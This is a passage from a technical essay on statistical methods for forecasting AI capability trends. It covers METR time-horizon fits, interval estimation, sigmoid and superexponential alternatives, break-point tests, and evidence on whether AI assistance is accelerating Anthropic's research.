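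ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias, which would arise if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the error would no longer cancel. For example, the engineers who did the 10-hour tasks might have been twice as fast, relative to a typical engineer, as those who did the one-minute tasks. The range from one minute to 10 hours would then cover 10.2 doublings instead of 9.2, and the true doubling time would be about 10% shorter than the measured one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

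## Fitting a trend and its range of error

To turn models' time horizons into a trend, a forecaster usually chooses the models that count as the frontier, fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons, estimates how far the line could be wrong, and extends it into the future. Least squares can fit a line to almost any data, so most of the assumptions lie in the choice of points and the range of error around the line.

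### The standard procedure

METR's original time-horizon paper shows the procedure at its plainest. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, took frontier models released between 2019 and 2025 and fitted

log₂(horizon) = α + β · (release date) + noise

by ordinary least squares. Here β is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/β. It came to 207 days. They then re-estimated the horizons and refitted the line on each of 10,000 bootstrap samples. The middle 95% of the doubling times ran from 166 to 240 days. Extending the trend, they expected a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

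The extrapolation depends on the slope staying constant. A textbook range of error also requires residuals that are independent, have equal variance and, at least in small samples, are normally distributed. Any of these conditions can fail, and the choice of models can introduce problems before the fitting starts.

A model joins the frontier when its measured horizon beats every earlier one, so the trend line follows a running maximum. Each record reflects both ability and luck in the measurement, and the luck tends to grow with the number of models measured. Suppose METR measures ten equally good models, each with an independent error of half a doubling. On average, the highest-scoring model will look about 0.77 doublings better than it is, whereas a single model measured alone has no such bias. If the field grew from one model to ten over three years, this bias would add about a quarter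 of a doubling a year to the slope. In practice the effect should be smaller, because the models take the same tasks and their errors are far from independent.

METR also chooses which models to measure. Its page of running results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says it should not be treated as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. According to *how to game the metr plot*, METR adds models only when it expects them to push the frontier, and a log-linear trend then follows almost automatically from the logistic curve. The selection is a fair worry, but a log-linear trend doesn't follow from it. Choosing record-breakers guarantees that the line rises but not that its slope is constant, and as Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates play no part in estimating the horizons.

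The models are tested on the same tasks, so their errors are correlated. If METR draws tasks that are easy for AI models, it will overestimate every horizon. As with the human times, an error common to all the horizons leaves the slope unchanged, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. Neighbouring models often share training methods, which also correlates their errors, but these errors don't cancel out of the slope. If each residual has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, the true standard error of the slope in a long series is about 1.7 times the textbook value.

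The residuals are not equally spread either. The error bars have historically been about a factor of 2 in each direction, but they are much wider for Opus 4.6, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that weighting the models differently hardly changed the slope, but they checked this before the noisiest measurements were made. Those measurements are also at the end of the line, where they affect the slope most. With 11 evenly spaced models over three years, doubling the last model's horizon raises the slope by 0.15 doublings a year, while doubling the middle model's horizon doesn't change it.

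The assumption of normal residuals affects whether a model looks surprisingly good. Kwa and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 lay above the long-run trend with p = 0.006, and suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024 and early 2025. If that p-value comes from a normal distribution, using a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance would raise it to between 0.01 and 0.02. The result would still be surprising, but it would be weaker evidence of a faster trend.

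### A range for the line and a range for the next model

A confidence interval covers the position of the trend line. A prediction interval covers a new model, which will land some way off even a perfectly known line. For n models with residual standard deviation s, the textbook formulas at date t are

confidence: fitted value ± q · s · √( 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S )

prediction: fitted value ± q · s · √( 1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/S )

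where t̄ is the average release date, S is the sum of squared distances from it, and q comes from a Student-t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. The extra 1 under the square root is the noise in the new model itself.

The table gives 95% ranges for an illustrative trend fitted to 11 frontier models spaced evenly over three years, with residuals of half a doubling. Each range is expressed as factors above and below the forecast.

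| Forecast for | Confidence interval | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| The next model, about 4 months after the last | ×/÷ 1.7 | ×/÷ 2.5 |
| One year after the last | ×/÷ 1.9 | ×/÷ 2.8 |
| Three years after the last | ×/÷ 3.1 | ×/÷ 4.0 |

The gap matters most for the near future. In this example, the next model's result has about a 25% chance of falling outside the 95% confidence interval, even though every assumption holds. A reader who mistakes the shaded band on a chart for the range of likely results will wrongly conclude from about one release in four that the trend has broken.

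Published error bands usually show uncertainty about the trend line. Kwa and colleagues label theirs a 95% confidence interval. They produce it by resampling tasks and attempts while keeping the same set of AI models, so it shows how the trend might have looked with other tasks. It doesn't include the scatter of individual models around the trend or allow for a change in the trend after the last observation. The interval of 166 to 240 days has the same limitations.

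With few models, the prediction interval should come from a heavy-tailed distribution even if the noise is normal, because the forecaster must also estimate how large the noise is. The chance of a result more than three standard errors above the forecast is 0.7% with 11 models and 2.0% with six, compared with 0.13% under a normal distribution. Six is a realistic number, since METR's early hint of a faster trend in 2024, with a doubling every three to five months, rested on six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*.

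### Which years and which tasks

METR later enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-measured 14 models. It calls the old results Time Horizon 1.0 and the new ones Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling times below are in days, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

| Models fitted | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth in one year, using 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | ×3.6 |
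| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | ×6.9 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | ×17 |

METR did not re-measure the models from before 2023, so the 1.1 figure in the top row combines old measurements with new ones. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues reportedly puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days, a rate at which the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

The choice of starting year changes the one-year forecast by a factor of 4.7. The choice of noise distribution usually matters much less. With residuals of half a doubling, replacing normal noise with a Student-t of the same variance and three degrees of freedom lowers the top of a 95% range by about 4% and raises the 1-in-1,000 forecast by a factor of 2.6. The shape of the noise matters as much as the starting year only for outcomes rarer than about 1 in 2,000. For a forecast of next year's typical frontier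 model, it therefore makes more sense to settle the starting year before debating the tails.

The choice of window also changes the forecast dates. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 with a measured horizon of 12 hours, was 3.8 doublings short of one working month. At 89 days per doubling, a model would reach a month in January 2027; at 131 days, in June 2027; at 196 days, in February 2028. All three dates are earlier than the range Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025. They also start from a single record-breaking measurement, and such measurements tend to be too high.

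A trend fitted to a short window reflects recent changes sooner but uses less data, and a forecaster can choose a window that gives a dramatic result. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. Each one-year figure depends on a handful of models, so the apparent steady acceleration may not be real.

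METR's two suites give different doubling times partly because they measure horizons on different scales. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven AI models with horizons on both suites and found that each doubling under version 1.0 corresponds to about 1.2 doublings under version 1.1 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). Dividing the old doubling times by 1.206 turns 165 days into 137 and 109 days into 90, close to METR's new figures of 131 and 89. The change of scale is therefore enough to explain most of the apparent speed-up between versions, although seven models are weak evidence for the conversion. It doesn't explain why the trend since 2024 is faster than the trend since 2019, because that difference also appears within the old suite.

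METR points out that the new doubling time since 2023 lies inside the old confidence interval, but this is only limited reassurance. The interval describes how much the estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so their estimates ought to agree much more closely than the interval implies.

Nobody knows which suite has the better scale for long tasks. METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. In its January note on limitations, METR reports a warning from Tom Cunningham, who works there, that it could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if those estimates are systematically too long or too short. ErnestScribbler found that other errors in the human times change doubling times by less than 10%. The problem also extends beyond METR's tasks. When Kwa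 and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, against 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks.

### What heavy-tailed errors do to a fit

A forecaster can limit the pull of a single strange model on the line by assuming Student-t noise. The fit then behaves like least squares with a weight on each model of

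weight = (ν + 1) / (ν + (r/s)²)

where r is the model's residual, s is the scale of the noise and ν is the degrees of freedom. With ν = 3, a model that lies 3s from the line gets a quarter of the weight of a model on the line, and one that lies 5s away gets about a tenth. The pull on the line is the residual times the weight. It peaks at about 1.7s and then declines, so a wildly surprising model moves the trend less than a mildly surprising one.

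This is the right response to a freak result, but not to a real change in the trend. Suppose 12 frontier models are released three months apart, with horizons that at first double every six months and lie exactly on the line. In one case, only the last model departs from the line. In the other, the doubling time falls to three months for the last three models. The last model is 1.5 doublings above the old line in both cases. The table uses ν = 3 and s = 0.25 doublings.

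| What happened | Least squares | Student-t fit |
|---|---|---|
| One-off shock (true doubling time 6 months) | 5.4 months; next forecast 1.4 times too high | 5.9 months; next forecast 1.04 times too high |
| Slope change (true doubling time now 3 months) | 5.0 months; next forecast 2.1 times too low | 5.3 months; next forecast 2.7 times too low |

The Student-t fit is almost exactly right after the shock, but after the slope change it treats the newest and most informative model as an outlier, giving it about a sixth of the weight of a model on the line. Least squares also does badly after the slope change, because it fits nine old models and only three new ones. A line through the last four models would have given the true rate, but the shock would have shifted such a line far too much.

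Assuming heavy-tailed noise also widens the forecast range at the extremes, so the next large deviation looks less surprising. A forecaster who makes this assumption will be slow to notice a break in the trend, because the new points barely move the fitted slope and their large residuals no longer look unusual. It is safer to check the signs of the residuals too, because a run of positive ones suggests that the trend has changed.

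### The sigmoid of February 2026

So far the trend has been a straight line in the logarithm, which is exponential growth in hours. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that an S-shaped curve fits METR's data at least as well:

horizon = γ · σ( δ₁ · date + δ₂ )

A sigmoid grows exponentially at first, slows after its inflection point and levels off at γ. METR had said that any inflection lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted the curve to 15 frontier models and put the inflection point in the past, on 6 June 2025. They presented the sigmoid as a plausible alternative to the exponential and did not claim that their forecast was rigorous.

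The sigmoid fitted by Ge and colleagues came much closer to the measured horizons than METR's curve, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in its logarithm, so the comparison favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. The choice between the two scales is an assumption about noise. Missing GPT-4's horizon of about 5 minutes by a factor of 2 adds 29 to the sum of squared errors in minutes, while missing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by only 10% adds about 300. The last few models therefore largely determine the sigmoid, and the first five years, when horizons grew from seconds to minutes, have almost no effect on it.

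Later measurements went against the sigmoid fit. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. Horizons were around 100 minutes at the fitted inflection point in mid-2025, so the ceiling should be a little over three hours. METR had published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 seven weeks before the date on the preprint, but Ge and colleagues' data stop at the model before it. That result alone could not rule out the fitted ceiling, because its interval went down to 1 hour 49 minutes. Opus 4.6 then measured 12 hours, and Cotra gives 5.3 hours as the lower end of its interval. Version 1.1 of METR's suite gives longer horizons for recent models, but even if the ceiling rises by 55%, as GPT-5's horizon did, it only just reaches that lower end.

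Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two components:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

Both components are sigmoids in time, and the reasoning component applies only to models trained to reason step by step before answering. The base component passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the fit puts the reasoning component's in June 2026. This version stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so Opus 4.6 cannot be used to test it. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months in November is better evidence and shows no plateau, although a slowdown lasting a few months might not be visible in a trend fitted over a longer period.

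The idea behind the model is partly persuasive. Ge and colleagues prove that if several technologies multiply together and each follows a sigmoid, the product grows exponentially for a while and then stops. Continued exponential growth then depends on new breakthroughs arriving as old ones run out. But the product's growth rate can only fall, because each technology that matures removes some of the growth. Yet METR's doubling times have become shorter. The fitted model can match that only because it has reasoning switch on in late 2024, and another such switch would restart growth.

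METR's case against logistic trends is that data from the left side of the curve barely constrain the ceiling. The algebra supports this. At horizon h, a sigmoid with ceiling γ equals its initial exponential multiplied by 1 − h/γ. At 30% of the ceiling, the gap between the two curves is only half a doubling, about the size of the noise in one model's horizon. The data so far therefore can neither rule out nor support a ceiling three or four times today's best horizon.

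*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the Wharton curve first among forecasts that predicted a plateau too early, before official forecasts that repeatedly predicted solar power would level off. For trends that nobody understands, it recommends Lindy's law, under which the median forecast is that a trend will last as long again as it already has. Dating the current era of AI from 2019, it gives a median forecast of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two.

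Lindy's law itself makes a strong assumption about tails. It treats a trend's lifetime as following a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1, for which the expected remaining lifetime is infinite. With a tail index of 2, the chance that the trend ends within two years is 40%, and its median remaining life is under three years. With a thin-tailed exponential lifetime, the trend's age would have no bearing on how long it has left. The starting date matters just as much. If the trend last changed at the beginning of 2024, Lindy's law gives a 41% chance of another change, possibly a speed-up, within two years of December 2026.

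### Curves that bend upward

Other forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially. The usual argument is that an AI model as capable as a person at tasks of every length would have an unlimited horizon, which an exponential never reaches. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compares AI models with people's reliability at each task length, instead of with a fixed 50% success rate. Horizons measured this way have risen much more steeply, and a superexponential curve fits them better than an exponential.

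In a simple version, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before. If the first takes 131 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, ten doublings take 853 days, instead of 1,310 with a constant doubling time, and the horizon becomes infinite after 1,310 days. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, ten of them take 2,088 days. These curves are very hard to tell apart early on. After three doublings, the accelerating one is only 38 days ahead of the exponential. According to METR's January note, changing the corresponding parameter in the AI Futures Project's model moves the arrival of a fully automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

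Moss, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, tested several shapes on METR's data. He estimated task difficulty, model ability and the trend together, with ability following a straight line, a quadratic, a power of time or a curve with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well. Their forecasts for a horizon of 125 years, which he uses as a marker for automated coding, were very different:

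| Trend in ability | Mean date of a 125-year horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power of time | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Curve with a ceiling | almost never | – |

Each range assumes that its own curve is correct, so none of them describes the full uncertainty. The ranges are also too narrow because Moss treated the human times as exact. When he tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date, his estimate of that date stayed practically the same after he saw the data, because the data contained no information about it.

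Forecasts from a specific accelerating curve can still fail. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about AI that automates AI research, included a superexponential line that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. In August, GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which a commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called strong evidence against the line. Opus 4.5, which led METR's chart at the end of the year, had an 80% horizon of about 42 minutes, according to a METR researcher's reply to Moss. That is roughly a sixth of the forecast.

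More recent evidence is split. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it has historically, and METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If METR is right, AI's contribution to AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. But Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% horizons are 111 times what OpenAI has measured on its internal work and 114 times what Google has. A scenario can forecast the speed of research well without forecasting horizons on messy work well.

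### The prior on doubling times

Forecasters who simulate the future need a probability distribution for the doubling time, because a single estimate would make the results look far too certain. The AI 2027 model used lognormal priors, and one critic argued that they inflated the chance of very fast progress.

Whether it does depends on the alternative. An illustrative lognormal prior, not the model's own, might have a median doubling time of four months, with a 10% chance of less than two months and a 10% chance of more than eight. This prior is symmetric between halving and doubling the doubling time, but the growth it implies is lopsided. In a year, the horizon grows 8-fold at the median, 2.8-fold at the slow end and 64-fold at the fast end.

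A forecaster could instead put a normal distribution on the growth rate, in doublings per year, or on the doubling time. Every case in the table has a median of four months.

| Prior | Under 2 months | Under 1 month | Over 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 10% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Normal growth rate, matched at the slow end | 0.5% | practically zero | 10% |
| Normal doubling time, matched at the fast end | 10% | 2.7% | 0.5% |

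The critic is right that the lognormal gives more weight to extremely fast progress than a normal distribution over growth rates does. It makes a doubling time under two months about 20 times as likely. But a normal distribution over doubling times gives such progress even more weight than the lognormal does, so the objection fails when that is the alternative. Both normal distributions also allow implausible or meaningless outcomes. The first gives a 0.5% chance that horizons shrink, and the second gives a 0.5% chance that the doubling time is negative.

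The critic's complaint captures only part of the problem with the lognormal. Over a year, the horizon is multiplied by 2 raised to the power of the number of doublings. If that number is lognormal, the expected horizon is infinite, as it is with Student-t noise on the logarithm of the horizon. Any average over simulated futures then depends on the few fastest runs.

Past data can narrow the prior only to a limited extent. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, spans a factor of 1.5, while the illustrative prior spans a factor of 4 between its 10th and 90th percentiles. Most of the extra width must come from the possibility that the rate of progress will change, and the shape of a lognormal only crudely represents a judgement about how often the rate changes and by how much.

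## Testing whether the trend has changed

A forecaster who suspects that the rate of AI progress has changed can test for it. The standard tests compare one straight line through the scores with two lines, one on each side of some date. These tests work well for a change that happened years ago, but most people want to know about the last few months. Only a handful of models have come out since a change that recent, so one extreme score can look like a new trend.

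### One line or two

The two-line model is

score = α + β · t + J · [ γ + δ · (t − τ) ] + noise

where τ is the date of the break and J is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The level shift is γ and the slope change is δ. Setting γ to zero makes the lines meet at τ, which gives the usual piecewise-linear fit, a line with a kink in it.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applies the two-line model to a very small sample of 17 frontier models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. The benchmark measures how well a model designs and interprets experiments on eight AI research problems, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Its main measure is a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the best human expert needs to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needs. A single line fitted to the logarithm of the multiplier leaves 18% of the variance unexplained, while two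 separate lines leave 4%.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement has to be larger than chance would produce. The Chow statistic measures it:

F = [ (S₁ − S₂) / 2 ] / [ S₂ / (n − 4) ]

S₁ is the sum of squared residuals around one line, S₂ is the sum around two lines, and n is the number of models. The 2 is for the extra intercept and slope, and the 4 is the total number of intercepts and slopes in the two-line model. F is 26.5, though the rounded percentages above give about 23. If the trend hasn't changed, the noise is normal, and the forecaster named the date before seeing the data, F should exceed 3.8 only 5% of the time with 17 models.

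Another approach charges a price for each extra parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = n · ln(S/n) + k · ln(n)

where k is the number of parameters and the lower value wins. A break adds three parameters (γ, δ and τ), which cost 8.5 points with 17 models. The better fit saves 25.6 points, so the two-line model wins easily.

Jaffe and Sherburn did not choose the break date in advance. They tried all 12 release dates that leave at least three models on each side and kept the one with the largest F, which was 26.5. The largest of 12 F values will often be high even if the trend never changed. To correct for this, they built 3,000 artificial histories with no break by drawing at random from the residuals of the single-line fit, and repeated the whole search on each. Fewer than one in a thousand of these histories produced an F as large as 26.5.

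The correction decides the result for their other measure, which compares the model's final score with the expert's and ignores how long the model took. The largest F for this measure is 7.2. If the break date had been named in advance, the chance of a value this large would be about 0.8%. After the correction it is 12%, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single line. Using BIC, they would have chosen two lines, because the second line improves the fit by 12.7 points and adds a penalty of 8.5. BIC penalizes the break date like any other parameter, and that penalty is too small when the analyst has searched a dozen dates in a sample of 17.

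The compute multiplier and the final score come from the same runs, but only the compute multiplier shows a clear break in trend. It doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since. The final score has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the final score rose from 1.01 to 1.14 times the expert's, while the compute multiplier rose from 0.84 to 2.30. Late in a run, small improvements probably take many hours, so a slightly better model reaches the expert's score in far less time. The break in the compute multiplier seems real, but it gives forecasters little reason to expect faster growth in the quality of the final result.

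Even a highly significant break can have an uncertain date. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs, the best date was 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2, in only 48% of the samples. With the date fixed, the 95% interval for the new doubling time is 2.3 to 4.8 months. Choosing the date again in each sample widens the interval to 1.7 to 5.0 months.

The correction itself assumes thin tails. It draws residuals from 17 models, so the artificial histories contain no shock larger than those already seen. It also draws them independently, although the errors of neighbouring models are correlated. Both simplifications make a break look more significant than it is. However, if there was a break, the single line fits badly and its residuals overstate the noise, which makes the break look less significant.

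### The acceleration of 2024

The best-supported break in the trend of general AI capability came in 2024. Ho and colleagues fitted a kinked line to their index and estimated that the break occurred in April of that year. The index rose 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after. On the published ECI scale, where the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150, the rate rose from roughly 8 points a year to 16. The estimated date is several months before OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models that probably caused the change.

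Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines the question by asking which curve would have forecast best. Its four measures are the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The eight candidate curves are:

- a straight line;
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models;
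- a line with at most one break, if BIC favours a break;
- a line whose slope rises with the logarithm of time;
- a quadratic;
- a power of time;
- an exponential;
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early part of the data and compared its predictions with the scores of the following six months. It then added one observation at a time, repeating the fit and comparison until the data ran out. A curve with needless parameters tends to forecast badly, so this method needs no explicit penalty like BIC. Because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with only the major numbered releases, and with daily values in place of individual models, and reached the same main conclusions.

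Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration. The separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts across those three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast, so both the level and the slope of the trend changed in 2024. Several of the upward-bending curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the data are consistent with either a sudden break or gradual acceleration.

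On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, a setting developers have not trained for. The data also cover only about a year of models from before reasoning models, which is too short a period to give a good chance of detecting a break. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

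The curve that performed best relies partly on hindsight, because nobody could have sorted models into reasoning and non-reasoning before the first reasoning model existed. The result is good evidence that the trend changed, but weaker evidence that a forecaster using the same method in mid-2024 would have predicted the change.

### How soon a faster trend shows up

Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test how quickly they could detect a doubling in the rate of progress with their index. In a typical run, 600 models appear over ten years, each with scores on a quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the rate doubles at the start of 2027. They fitted a kinked line to the frontier models, estimating the break date and the slopes before and after it, and counted an acceleration as detected once the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

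With moderate noise, they detected the doubling two to three months after it began. Noise made the most difference. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline multiplied the delay by 4.1 on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. Surprisingly, a fourfold speed-up was only slightly easier to detect than a doubling.

If sixty new models are released a year, 10 to 15 come out in the time needed to detect a change in the trend. A single developer might take well over a year to release that many, so the three-month figure doesn't apply to questions about one company.

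Early detection also comes with many false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, the method detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance that the pace of progress has recently doubled, and the method never misses a real doubling. An alarm then raises the chance only to 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag periods for further investigation. On the real data it raised no alarm, because the measured speed-up of 1.95 times fell just short of their threshold of 2.

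All the simulated noise is normal. Ho and colleagues justify this by the residuals in their real data, which look roughly normal. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't reject normality (p ≈ 0.81), but the Shapiro–Wilk, Anderson–Darling and Jarque–Bera tests do. Departures from normality in the tails would explain the disagreement, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is least sensitive there, while Anderson–Darling gives the tails extra weight and Jarque–Bera is based on skewness and kurtosis. With heavier-tailed noise, a large shock near the end of the record would look like a steeper slope more often, so the false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 38%.

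### Claude Mythos Preview

This problem arose in earnest in April 2026, with a single model. Anthropic tracks its own models with AECI, a version of the ECI that includes internal benchmarks. A line through the scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rose 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, scored about 5.8 points above that line, or five months of progress at the old rate. Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and scored about 1.0 point above the line.

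| Diagnosis | Expected gap for Opus 4.7 | Expected gap a year after Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| One-off shock | 0 | 0 |
| Level shift | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Level shift, and the slope doubled | 6.1 | 19.4 |
| No level shift; the slope doubled five months earlier | 6.1 | 19.4 |

All gaps are measured in AECI points above the old line. A forecaster who gives equal odds to a plain level shift and a shift with a doubled slope gets an average gap of 12.6 points, which matches neither forecast. Publishing both forecasts with their odds is more honest than publishing the average.

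The measured gap for Opus 4.7 is evidence against the last three rows if they apply to all of Anthropic's models. The gap is consistent with a one-off shock, or with a level shift limited to a new and larger kind of model.

Slope estimates did not help at this stage. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's figures for two possible break dates. With a break at Opus 4.5, the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With a break at Opus 4.6, the next frontier model in the series, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The new slope in the second case depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, so it adds little evidence beyond that model's unexpectedly high score.

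The article then calculates the effect of a lasting change of that size, which it considers unlikely. It converts the AECI gain into a time horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview and assumes that the horizon doubles every month. After seven months it would be 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. With the doubling time of about 3.6 months in METR's November update, the horizon would double less than twice in seven months, reaching around 330 hours. The article concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, which was reasonable on the evidence available in April.

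People have offered four main explanations for the jump, each with a different implication for the forecast.

Mythos Preview may have scored above the old trend line because it is a larger model. Leaked information described it as part of a new tier above Opus. If Anthropic moved to a bigger model earlier than usual, the progress came early, and later scores should drift back toward the line. However, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that training Mythos Preview took about 10²⁷ operations, which is roughly on Epoch AI's long-run trend for compute.

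Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, and a developer that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals already use. If this explains the rapid progress, it should last only until Anthropic has caught up or exhausted the gains from those methods.

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, most benchmarks are too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and few tests and models link Anthropic's internal results to the public ones. Some outside tests show no jump. *How good is Mythos?* finds the model almost exactly on trend in Microsoft's cybersecurity evaluation. It is also on trend on CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, where it scores 83.1% against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. A jump on the AECI and none on CyberGym could both be real, but the difference weakens the case for a general leap.

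If AI models were speeding up the research that produces their successors, the slope of the trend should keep rising. Anthropic ruled this out for Mythos Preview after interviewing the researchers involved and attributing the identifiable gains to people working without significant AI help. But it also polled 130 technical staff, who reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from the new model. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considers a true fourfold speed-up of all their work very unlikely.

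A productivity gain for researchers produces a much smaller gain in overall progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain, and the company estimated that doubling the rate of progress would take about ten times that, or around 40-fold. If progress grows as a power of research labour, this implies an exponent of about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt estimates that the same gain makes progress 1.75 times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.40.

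### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added more data in November. A small team spent 11 weeks with internal data on unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate. The AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

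The choice of analysis widens that range. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ran from 1.1 times the old rate, which is practically no change, to 2.9 times, depending on how it treated the benchmarks. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR settled on about twice the old rate and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

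METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it accepts that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the 80% figure is taken literally, Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI assistance.

Outsiders can't check that attribution. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Cotra (2026) offers an indirect check in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by calculating what a doubling would require. Growth in training compute contributes part of overall progress and did not speed up, so improvements in algorithms would have to come 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter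 equally for finding those improvements, labour would have to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as research goes faster, so Cotra estimates that labour would have to rise perhaps tenfold today.

Anthropic's staff now informally report a gain of about twelvefold. With the two exponents above, that gives an overall speed-up of 1.6 to 2.7 times, a range that includes METR's 1.9. The agreement is encouraging, but it relies on people's impressions of their own productivity, which are known to be unreliable.

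The assessment does make a plain level shift at Mythos Preview, meaning one jump with no change in slope, unlikely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support a level shift, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. Including them also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The unreleased models may add less information than the same number of independent models would. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, points out that two of them share dates with public models, and infers that they are different versions of the same underlying model. If so, their errors would be far from independent.

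dprkay also raises the best objection to the simple doubling. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well too. Applied to the old line of 13.6 points a year, this puts the forecast for April 2027 about 14.4 points above the line. A jump with a doubled slope gives 19.4, and a jump alone 5.8. The objection therefore takes off about a quarter of the gap and leaves most of the acceleration in place. The uncertainty in METR's own estimate matters more: speed-ups of 1.5 and 2.8 times differ by almost 18 points after a year.

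### One break or several

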